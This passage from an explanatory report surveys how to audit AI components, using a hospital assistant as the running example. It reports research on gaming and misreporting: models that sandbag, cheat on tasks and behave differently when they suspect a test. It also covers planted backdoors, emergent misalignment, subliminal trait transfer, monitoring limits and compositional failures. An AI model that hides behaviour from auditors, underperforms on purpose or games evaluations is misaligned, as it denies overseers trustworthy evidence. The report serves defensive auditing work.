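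Even when the answers were coherent, the safety result depended on which requests were used. After mathematics training, a larger Llama model was safer than the original on one set of requests and less safe on another. On average, harmfulness rose in the first rounds of training and then declined, and both larger models finished close to their starting levels. These results make the earlier finding look less general, though they don't show that fine-tuning is safe. An auditor should read a sample of the answers before trusting a score, and should test a multiple-choice model with multiple-choice questions, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite evidence that putting harmful requests in that form can get around refusals.

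Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared published derivatives of two small models with the originals on 15 public tests. The scores run from 0 to 100, and the table gives the average number of points lost.

| Property | Llama-3.2-1B, eight versions | Qwen3-1.7B, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 4.9 | −0.7 (a slight gain) |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 4.8 | 2.3 |
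| Accepting harmless requests | −2.6 (a gain) | 20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 | 9.2 |

One of the eight Llama versions is an earlier base model, which its maker had not yet trained to follow instructions. Without it, the average loss on harmful requests is only 3.1 points. The researchers also chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so these averages don't describe published models in general.

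The variation between models is more informative. A Qwen derivative made for operating software tools was 18 points better than the original at refusing harmful requests, but 30 points worse at accepting harmless ones. A Llama derivative whose maker had set out to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests, while one trained to write code lost more. Han and Takahashi conclude that the published description of a model can't replace testing it. They also couldn't predict the damage well from a model's internals. They compared the direction in each model's representations that separates requests it refuses from those it accepts. Some derivatives in which this direction had hardly moved were still among the worst overall.

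### When a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves in situations that seem unrelated. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it general questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

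The wider misbehaviour didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone didn't cause it. This suggests that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. It identifies patterns of internal activity that correspond to different characters, and one of them, a "toxic persona", had a particularly strong influence on the misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the original behaviour.

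An audit of the original GPT-4o would have found no misaligned answers and given no indication of how fine-tuning on 6,000 examples could change the model. An auditor with only the training data would have had to notice the security flaws and then guess that training on them would change what the model said about humanity. Neither audit is a realistic basis for approval, which is one reason researchers have built auditing agents that examine the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned model together. Testing the fine-tuned model would usually reveal the change, but Betley and colleagues also trained a version that gave misaligned answers only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt.

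### Traits that the data doesn't show

Training data can pass on a trait even when a perfect reader would find nothing wrong with the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not in the right format and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. Numbers written by a misaligned model made a copy misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

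The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins, which suggests an explanation. Suppose a small change in weights, Δ_T, turned the original model into the owl-loving teacher. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in the model's outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about J·Δ_T. If a student starts from the same original and takes one small step towards copying them, its weights change by

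Δ_S = η × Jᵀ·J·Δ_T

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the two changes, Δ_T·Δ_S, equals η × |J·Δ_T|², which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. A student with other starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

This covers one small step in which the student copies the teacher's exact output numbers, while the students in the owl experiment saw only the text. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect in text to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Excluding these tokens from training mostly prevented the transfer. The effect was also fragile, since paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. It may therefore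 rarely happen by accident, but an auditor still can't rule it out by reading the data.

The auditor can ask where the training data came from. If the medical software company trained its adapter on reports written by another language model, the hospital should find out which model that was and whether it shares an ancestor with the hospital's own. If the two are related, the auditor should also test the model that wrote the reports. Auditing the hospital's unmodified language model would not reveal the trait, because the trait is in the adapter.

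### Which findings to keep

If the hospital freezes the encoder, probe results and certified limits for its representations still hold under their original conditions. The hospital needs to test again how the assistant uses those representations, as Jin and colleagues' results with frozen encoders show. If the hospital only writes prompts for its language model, it can expect the same groups to be disadvantaged as before, but it still has to measure by how much.

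After fine-tuning, the biases found in an upstream audit are most useful as a list of things to check. If the auditor found that the encoder reacts to the letter P, the hospital can run the same X-rays through the finished assistant with and without the letter. It should do this even if its own training images never contained the letter, because old biases last longest in those conditions. The hospital should also check the assistant for bias if the upstream audit found none, since its own records could introduce a new one.

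The auditor needs to measure refusals, excessive refusals and general conduct again after any fine-tuning or new adapter, using more than one set of requests and more than one judge. A different random seed can noticeably change the result, so the auditor should approve the exact file that the hospital will install rather than the recipe that produced it.

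## Can an auditor find behaviour that a component hides?

Auditors who test the exact file that the hospital will install can still miss hidden behaviour, which does not appear under ordinary testing. A version of GPT-4o, for example, gave misaligned answers only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. Someone may have planted such behaviour, or it may have developed unintentionally during training. It is hard to measure how often auditors find hidden behaviour in real components, because nobody knows which ones have it. Researchers therefore build models with known hidden behaviour and test whether auditors can find it.

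### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden aim, and other teams investigate the model to find out what the aim is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Their language model had learned to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered this aim. The team that failed had no access to the training data. One failure is weak evidence that the data made the difference, but later experiments also suggest that it did.

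The auditors did worse in another game from that year. They received five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and three of which were harmless decoys. They had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that they classified only one of the five correctly.

In the first game, the teams knew that there was something to find. In the second, any given model might have had no hidden behaviour, so the auditors could either miss a hidden behaviour or report one that wasn't there. An auditor who has to approve or reject a component is in the same position as the auditors in the second game.

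### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human auditors are scarce, and nobody can usefully repeat an audit after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. They chose 14 behaviours and trained each into four copies of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, using different methods. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many answers, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy, appear only in particular contexts. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

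The agent investigates a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations of every model with each of 13 sets of tools. Every set let the agent chat with the model normally, and most added one other tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
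| A second AI sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes the first words of many answers for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, but the agent writes its own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

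The three best tools don't require the model's weights, although a company that rents out a model may not let customers use it in all of these ways. The tools helped because a second AI wrote many different inputs. When the agent had to write its own, it often didn't. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the text-continuation tool, the agent never used it.

Tools that read or change a model's internal activity were less useful on average, but they helped with some models. One model had a bias against regulating AI that appeared only in discussions of specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. The agent found it in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which splits internal activity into patterns that people can label, and in 14 of 16 with a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity. Two of the tools in which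 a second AI writes the inputs did slightly better, with 15 of 16.

How useful a tool was depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. For the easiest of the four groups, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3 per cent, and internal tools improved on ordinary chat by about seven points. For the hardest group, the average was 22.2 per cent, no tool raised the agent's success by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve lowered it. An auditor cannot know which group a real component resembles, so a tool's good record on one kind of test model is not a strong reason to rely on it.

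Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces the right evidence but the agent still fails to find the behaviour. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools distracted the agent. For example, the tool meant to make models more honest often led them to confess to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

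These success rates probably overstate how well the agent would perform in an approval process. Every model in the collection has a planted behaviour, so the agent could never raise a false alarm about a clean one. It could also make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. The researchers add that behaviour planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than behaviour that develops more diffusely.

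### An auditing agent as an approval gate

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured false alarms as well. Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune the company's models on data they upload. In the study, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 examined each fine-tuned model before anyone could use it. The agent could read the training data, ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions, and run tests. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the company would block any job that scored above a chosen threshold.

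With each set of tools, the agent audited eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones 20 times each, for 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The harmful models reproduced published attacks that basic content filters on the training data don't catch, including versions of the emergent misalignment and subliminal learning experiments. The table gives the share of the 160 audits in which the agent detected the harmful model, at three false alarm rates.

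| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, queries and a standard safety test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, queries and a safety test the agent could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with summaries of the whole dataset | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
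| All tools, including running its own code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With queries alone, the agent caught 1.4 per cent of the harmful jobs, barely more than the 1 per cent a company would catch by blocking 1 per cent of all jobs at random. Many of the harmful models looked fairly safe when the agent asked ordinary harmful questions, and it had to read the training data to learn what else to ask. This could be a serious problem for the hospital, because the medical software company may refuse to share the radiology reports it used to train its adapter, since they are patients' records.

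With 100 audits of harmless models, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm, so the figure of 56.2 per cent depends on how the agent scored a single audit. To avoid that false alarm, the company would have to raise its threshold, and the detection rate would fall to 6.2 per cent. This dependence on one audit probably also explains why adding dataset summaries seems to reduce detection from 47.7 to 4.2 per cent and adding the ability to run code seems to restore it. The last column allows five false alarms and is much steadier, with the last four sets of tools within 2.5 points of each other. The middle column is therefore weak evidence that an auditor needs every tool.

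Some of the false alarms were partly justified. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were of little use. The agent also gave high risk scores to a model trained on questions about proteins and disease, because it misclassified the material as false medical information. A radiology adapter could plausibly cause the same false alarm.

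Detection also depends on which AI does the auditing. With data and queries, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6 per cent of the harmful models at the 1 per cent false alarm rate, compared with 20.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Much stronger models have since been released and might well do better, but people who want to conceal something can use them too.

### Rare harm and many false alarms

Suppose a service receives 100,000 submissions, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and its gate performs as the agent did with all tools.

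| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,055 | 98,945 | 100,000 |

The gate catches 56 harmful submissions, misses 44 and wrongly flags 999. If b is the share of submissions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flagged submissions that are harmful is

b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

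Here, a flagged submission has about a 5.3 per cent chance of being harmful, or one in 19. A flag from this gate therefore justifies a closer look but is weak grounds for rejection. Approval modestly reduces the chance that a submission is harmful, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,250.

The number of false alarms is the least certain part of this calculation. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, one false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7 per cent, which would mean flagging roughly 4,700 harmless submissions instead of 999. That limit assumes the 100 audits were independent, but they were 20 repetitions on each of five models.

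The effect of a second review stage depends on which submissions it covers. Suppose experts examine only the 1,055 flagged submissions, recognise 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly uphold 5 per cent of the flags on harmless ones. They would reject about 50 harmful submissions and 50 harmless ones, so half of the rejections would be correct. But 50 harmful submissions would get through instead of 44, because the experts would release six that the agent had caught and would never see the ones it had missed. To find the missed ones, they would also have to review the approved submissions, of which only one in 2,250 is harmful.

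Egler and colleagues tested a different kind of second stage, which reviews every submission. Ten agents audit the same model separately, then another agent reads their reports, investigates further and gives the final score. Using only data and queries, the group detected 49.4 per cent of harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single agent. This is the study's most encouraging result, but even 100 audits without a false alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 3 per cent.

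A single audit with data and queries cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Running ten audits and a final review on each of 100,000 submissions would therefore cost a service more than a million dollars. The expense would be negligible for the hospital, which has only one adapter to check.

### Comparing a model before and after

An auditor can compare the host model with and without an adapter, an advantage that a model trained from scratch does not offer. If the host is trustworthy, anything suspicious must come from adding the adapter.

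Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, searched for a backdoor by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a secret phrase activates. In this case, the phrase made a small model write code that contacted the wrong web address. For each original weight matrix W₀ and its fine-tuned version W₁, a script computes the change ΔW = W₁ − W₀ and finds the main directions u in which that change alters the model's internal state. It multiplies each direction by E, the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. The result, E·u, has one number per token, and the most extreme numbers belong to the tokens the fine-tuning affected most.

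A further calculation shows which tokens the last layer now favours in particular places. In one backdoored model, the change favoured "invalid" where a web address should end in "test", which happened in none of 22 clean models. The script puts these results on one page. A language model reads the page with a short description of the fine-tuning's purpose and decides whether anything else relevant to security has changed.

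The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, without anyone knowing the secret phrase or running text through the model. When the description said that the change of address was intended, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47. The hospital's auditor would need such a description too, since a radiology adapter is supposed to change how the model writes about lungs.

In 12 attempts, the method never found a backdoor that changed a single character of the address. It also flagged none of the 48 adapters with backdoors. The same reviewer caught 41 of those 48 when it read a comparison of the two models' outputs on six example tasks. This cheaper method also did slightly better than the first on fully fine-tuned models, catching 46 of 47. Bulut did not test the first method against an attacker who knew about it.

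Adapter weights can still contain usable evidence. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes an earlier method, Watch the Weights, which also finds the main directions of the weight change, then monitors activity along them while the model is in use. On adapters and other models with planted backdoors, it stopped up to 100 per cent of the requests that contained the secret phrase, with false alarms below 1 per cent. This could protect the hospital after installation, but the method checks individual requests, so the auditor can't use it to decide beforehand whether to approve the adapter.

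Kocher and colleagues compare outputs on a larger scale. They run both models on ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and calculate for every possible next token v after a passage x

Δ(v, x) = score after fine-tuning − score before

An auditor can record the tokens whose scores rise most at each position when the component is added, then count which ones come up most often. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes gives higher scores to words such as "cake" and "culinary" even in unrelated text. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to more than a third of the biases. The auditor needs every token's score but not the weights, and both models must split text into tokens the same way. For a radiology adapter, the auditor would expect a list full of medical words and would investigate anything else, such as the name of a drug company.

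Output comparisons can also miss simple faults. *Audit Before You Merge* caught an adapter for the wrong version of Llama by checking its stated base model. A comparison of next-token probabilities on short prompts would have missed it, because the two versions are so similar that the difference was no larger than for legitimate adapters.

All these methods require a trustworthy earlier version for comparison. Egler and colleagues assume that the original model is harmless, and Bulut assumes that the integrator trusts it. The hospital could compare its language model with and without the adapter, but any behaviour hidden in the language model would be present in both versions, so the comparison would not reveal it. An image encoder trained from scratch has no earlier version to compare.

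### Models that suspect a test

The statistics of clean test runs are valid only if a component behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is getting harder to defend for language models. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) notes that models often say they recognise a test and speculate about its purpose. Models that a hospital could download are also getting better at recognising tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

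A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and this affected a real choice. It found signs of this in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about how the behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, an auditor can't tell whether the test results are too favourable or too harsh.

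A model may behave better when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that they could complete by cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

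Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the other direction when they compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose made them worse.

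The two studies may be compatible, because peralice's sentence revealed both that there was a test and that it was about behaviour. If so, auditors should worry less about whether a model can recognise a test and more about whether it can guess what the test is for. Auditors can check this by running the same cases with and without a statement of the test's purpose. If the results differ greatly, they should not use either set to predict behaviour in the hospital.

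### Limits in theory and defences in practice

In theory, a component can hide behaviour that no efficient test would find. Defenders of auditing reply that perfect concealment is possible but not necessarily common, and that imperfect concealment is worth looking for. With all its tools and one false alarm, the agent of Egler and colleagues caught each of the eight kinds of harmful model at least some of the time. Defenders also reply that an auditor can use evidence about how a component was made, such as its training data and who made it, as well as tests of the finished product.

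Safety need not depend on detection alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that has no harmful aims. They then restrict what the model can access and monitor what it does, to limit the harm if that training fails. The plan is meant for systems that could plausibly appear over the next several steps of development, not for arbitrarily capable AI.

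This reply moves much of the burden from the audit to monitoring, which has its own problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Restrictions are more dependable where the hospital can state exactly what the assistant must never do. If the software team blocks all connections to outside addresses, a backdoor like Bulut's can't send patients' data anywhere. A hidden tendency to overlook certain tumours would be much harder to contain, because the assistant can't do its job without describing X-rays. A radiologist would have to read at least a sample of patients' images independently and compare the results.

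## If every component passes, can the combined system still fail?

A component can pass every test, have no hidden behavior and still do harm once it joins others. This is a compositional failure, in which the combined system fails in a way that none of its components does alone. Drexler warned in 2015 that safe components could make up risky systems, but had no measurements. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from AI agents whose harness changes as the agent learns from its work. The harness is everything around the language model that determines what it sees, remembers and can do. Nobody attacked these agents or designed the harness updates to cause harm.

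### Two acceptable updates

The paper illustrates the problem with an agent that follows a rule that members of an authorised group may access the bank accounts the agent knows about. One update to its instructions adds Bob to the group. Another adds an account called BoA to its memory. Neither update alone gives Bob access to BoA, because after the first the agent doesn't know about the account, and after the second Bob isn't authorised. Together they give him access, although nobody decided that he should have it.

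Something similar could happen in the hospital. One update might give the assistant a tool for booking scans, and another might add an instruction to complete routine follow-ups without asking. With only the tool, the assistant would ask a doctor first, and with only the instruction, it would have no way to book anything. With both, it could send a patient for a CT scan that no doctor had ordered.

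Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases by running each request with neither update, with each update alone, and with both. They counted a pair of updates as eligible only if the agent behaved safely in the first three runs and could still do its task with either update alone. They classed an eligible pair as a compositional failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates and the record of its actions showed that the combination was responsible, not chance variation between runs.

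The updates came from published methods that agents use to improve their own memory, prompts, skills (reusable procedures) and tools. The researchers tried them on three sets of safety tests.

| Tests | Eligible pairs | Failures | Eligible triples | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 9 | Too few to analyse |
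| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

Three updates can be applied in eight combinations, including none. A triple counted as a failure only if the other seven combinations were all acceptable. An auditor who had tested every update and every pair would therefore have approved all 18 failing triples.

The results show that compositional failures happen, but they are a poor guide to how often. All the experiments used one language model, Qwen3-32B. The AgentDojo requests were 60 versions of one refund calculation, and every pair included the same new tool, so the 22 failures may be largely the same failure repeated. Two failures in 11 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The researchers say they weren't trying to estimate how common the problem is in real systems.

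*MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a similar case involving a detector of fake medical images that improves itself in rounds. In one run, it accepted seven changes together, each safe on its own. The balance of its errors then reversed, so that it recognised 94 per cent of real images but only 72 per cent of fakes. Ten further rounds did not correct the imbalance.

### Too many combinations to test

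An obvious response is to test every combination. Suppose an agent has three types of component (memory, prompts and skills, and tools), and each has 20 possible states, such as 20 notes in memory. There are three ways to choose two of the types, and each gives 20 × 20 pairs, or 1,200 in all. There are also 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 triples, for a total of 9,200 combinations. With d types and n states of each, the number is

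(1 + n)ᵈ − 1 − d·n

because each type contributes one of its n states or nothing, and the auditor can leave out the empty selection and the d·n selections with a single state.

A new note in the memory can be combined with one of 20 prompts, one of 20 tools, or one of each, which creates 20 + 20 + 400 = 440 new combinations. If the hospital's assistant added 50 notes a day, each day's notes would create 22,000 new combinations, and testing them at one minute each would take more than two weeks.

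Even this count is too low, because it includes only combinations with one state of each type. Zhang and colleagues cite other work in which several memories, each harmless alone, together weakened an agent's safety. Each combination would also need testing on more than one request. But most combinations probably don't matter, because the assistant will never use those notes and tools for the same task.

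### Checking combinations as they occur

Zhang and colleagues built a monitor for failures caused by interactions between components. It keeps a map of component states that might affect each other, with links that can join three or more states because some failures occur only when three combine. When an update arrives, the monitor examines the part of the map near the changed states and proposes new links, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. While the agent works, the monitor records which states are active. Once every state in a link is active in the same context, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect and blocks it if it is unsafe.

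The table compares the monitor with checking every action and with SHE, an earlier method that tests the whole harness again after each update.

| Method | Failures left, AgentDojo (of 157) | Agent-SafetyBench (of 11) | Agent Security Bench (of 1,243) | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 22 | 2 | 19 | None |
| Testing the whole harness again (SHE) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 77–138 seconds |
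| Checking every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 81–140 seconds |
| The monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20–33 seconds |

With the monitor, at most 1.3 per cent of eligible pairs still failed, though it checked only 20 to 34 per cent of actions. The agent completed its task about as often as when every action was checked, or slightly more often. Retesting the whole harness was less effective. A set of tests may never activate two particular states together, so a dangerous pair can remain in an approved system until a later request activates both.

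The monitor had a large advantage because its checker used each benchmark's own definition of a safety violation. A hospital would have to write its own definition, and a misleading sentence in a report is harder to define than an unauthorised payment. The monitor also works only after installation, so the auditor could at most make approval conditional on having it in place.

### A better part and a worse system

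Replacing a component with a better one can also cause a compositional failure. One model can get better on its own test while a second model that uses its output gets worse, even after the second model is retrained. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-defeating improvement.

Researchers found examples of such failures in a system for self-driving cars. Two cameras side by side see an object in slightly different positions, and one model estimates this shift, d. The distance to the object is D = C/d, where C depends on the cameras. Other models use the distances to find cars and pedestrians. A small error e in the shift changes the estimated distance by about D² × e / C, so the same error changes the estimate for a car 50 metres away 25 times as much as for a pedestrian 10 metres away.

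The researchers trained one version of the first model to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in the shift. Measured by error in the shift, the second version was better, with an average of 1.21 compared with 1.28. But both car detectors were slightly less precise with the second version, with scores falling from 39.9 to 38.8 for one and from 33.6 to 32.8 for the other. This is probably because most cars are far away, where the second version was less accurate.

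One pedestrian detector's score fell much further, from 34.4 to 27.6, while the other's hardly changed on the same measure. The drop is more surprising because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the second version should have helped. However, the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were noisier in the second version. When the researchers trained them only on nearby pedestrians, both did better with the second version than with the first. The second version was therefore an improvement, but the detectors couldn't benefit from it until the researchers changed their training data.

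Wu and colleagues also describe how a system can get worse when its parts become more alike. Suppose the hospital has two models look for tumours and asks a radiologist to check every image on which they disagree. Out of 100 tumours, model A misses ten and model B misses eight others, so the radiologist sees all 18. The hospital then replaces A with a better model that misses only eight, but they are the same eight that B misses. The two models now agree on every image, so the radiologist checks none and the eight tumours go undiagnosed. Retraining the final step cannot recover them, because neither model supplies the missing information.

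Self-defeating improvements are probably the exception. Better inputs can help a great deal. With perfect distances, the first car detector's score rose from 39.9 to 68.1. But an auditor can't conclude that an upgrade will improve the assistant just because it beats the old version on a benchmark.

### Fair parts and unfair results

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves a comparable result about fairness. Its standard is that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision must have similar chances of each outcome. In one example, an employer and a seller of household goods compete for the only advertising slot on a web page, and the seller wins whenever both want it.

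Suppose an employer and a seller of household goods bid to show advertisements to two women who are equally qualified for a job. The employer bids for each woman with probability 0.8. The seller bids for one of them, a new mother, with probability 0.6 and for the other with probability 0.1, which is fair if new parents buy more household goods. The employer's advertisement appears only if the seller doesn't bid, so the new mother sees it with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the other woman with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The new mother is less than half as likely to see the job advertisement, even though each advertiser's bidding is fair by its own standard.

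Changing the rule for who wins doesn't solve this in general. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks on which people differ, there are classifiers that are fair separately but unfair together, whatever the rule for settling ties. Their remedy is for the page to pick one advertiser at random and show its advertisement only if that advertiser wants the space. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, each woman sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4. The page shows fewer advertisements this way, because the advertiser it picks may not want the space.

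Giving people a second chance can create a gap between groups as well. Suppose a programme offers follow-up scans to 75 per cent of patients in each of two groups. In the first group, every patient has a 75 per cent chance of an offer. In the second, half the patients have a 50 per cent chance and the other half are certain to get one. If the hospital runs the programme twice, independently, and offers a scan to anyone selected in either run, the expected rates become 93.75 per cent for the first group and 87.5 per cent for the second.

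Some components that look unfair separately can also make up a fair system. Dwork and Ilvento therefore conclude that testing the parts alone can't establish that a system is fair or unfair. A hospital that rejected every component with a gap between age groups might discard a useful one.

### Merging weights

So far the components have stayed separate inside the host. Developers also merge models by averaging their weights, which costs almost nothing and gives one file instead of several. The hospital might want to merge its radiology adapter with another for discharge letters, for example. If two specialists started from the same base model and training changed its weights by τ₁ and τ₂, a simple merge is

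merged weights = base weights + c × (τ₁ + τ₂)/2

where c controls how strongly the changes apply.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged a model specialised in mathematics with one specialised in programming in this way. Separately, the two models solved 84.4 and 81.8 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, but the merged model solved 22.0 per cent. It was also worse at programming than either original model.

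An auditor can predict some of these collapses by measuring how much the specialists' changes to each weight vary. If one specialist raises a weight by 3 and the other lowers it by 1, the average change is +1 and the variance is (3² + 1²)/2 − 1² = 4. Lee and colleagues average this variance over the weights to get I, and calculate a score of c × √(I/K) for K specialists. Of the 22 merges they studied, seven did much worse than the base model. A threshold on the score flagged five of these and none of the 15 harmless ones. They then predicted the outcomes of 14 further merges and got 12 right. The calculation takes minutes on an ordinary processor, so there is little reason to skip it. But a low score isn't enough for approval, since two of the seven bad merges had one.

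They also propose a repair that averages the changes and then shrinks them, removing those too small to stand out from the disagreement. This raised the merged model's score on the school problems to 81.4 per cent. On harder mathematics, the repaired model scored only 30.2 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent for the specialist, so the repair prevents a collapse but does not preserve everything the parts could do.

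Collapse may be more common when more components are merged. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged public adapters for one Mistral model in 25 random groups of eight. In about two-thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30 per cent of its original performance, and only one group kept every task within 10 per cent of its original performance. The choice of tasks mattered far more than the merging method.

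Cao and colleagues found that conflicts between weights hardly predicted the losses. This may be compatible with the findings of Lee and colleagues, although it seems to contradict them. Cao and colleagues used ratios and angles, which ignore the absolute size of the changes, while the score Lee and colleagues used depends on it. Cao and colleagues also compared each merged model with its specialists, whereas Lee and colleagues compared it with the base.

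Merging can damage safety training too. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of a small Gemma model to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and another to refuse harmful requests even when the user tried to trick it. They merged the two by four standard methods. The merged models still refused 81 to 85 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 88 per cent for the copy trained to refuse. But grading accuracy fell from 77.0 per cent to at most 12.9 per cent, worse than guessing.

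The two sets of changes were almost at right angles, so they didn't oppose each other. The refusal training dominated the result because it had changed the weights four to five times as much in every layer. Matching the amounts of training data did not restore the grading. This is one pair of skills in one small model, so the result may not generalise. Still, all four merged models would have passed a test of refusals alone, and a hospital could have ended up with an assistant that refuses reasonable questions because it can no longer tell mild risks from serious ones.

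Merging can also improve safety. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that restore safety training lost in fine-tuning, and others that subtract the weight changes associated with toxic language. The auditor therefore has to test a merged model as a new component rather than assume it is worse than its parts.

### Soup, salad and bricks

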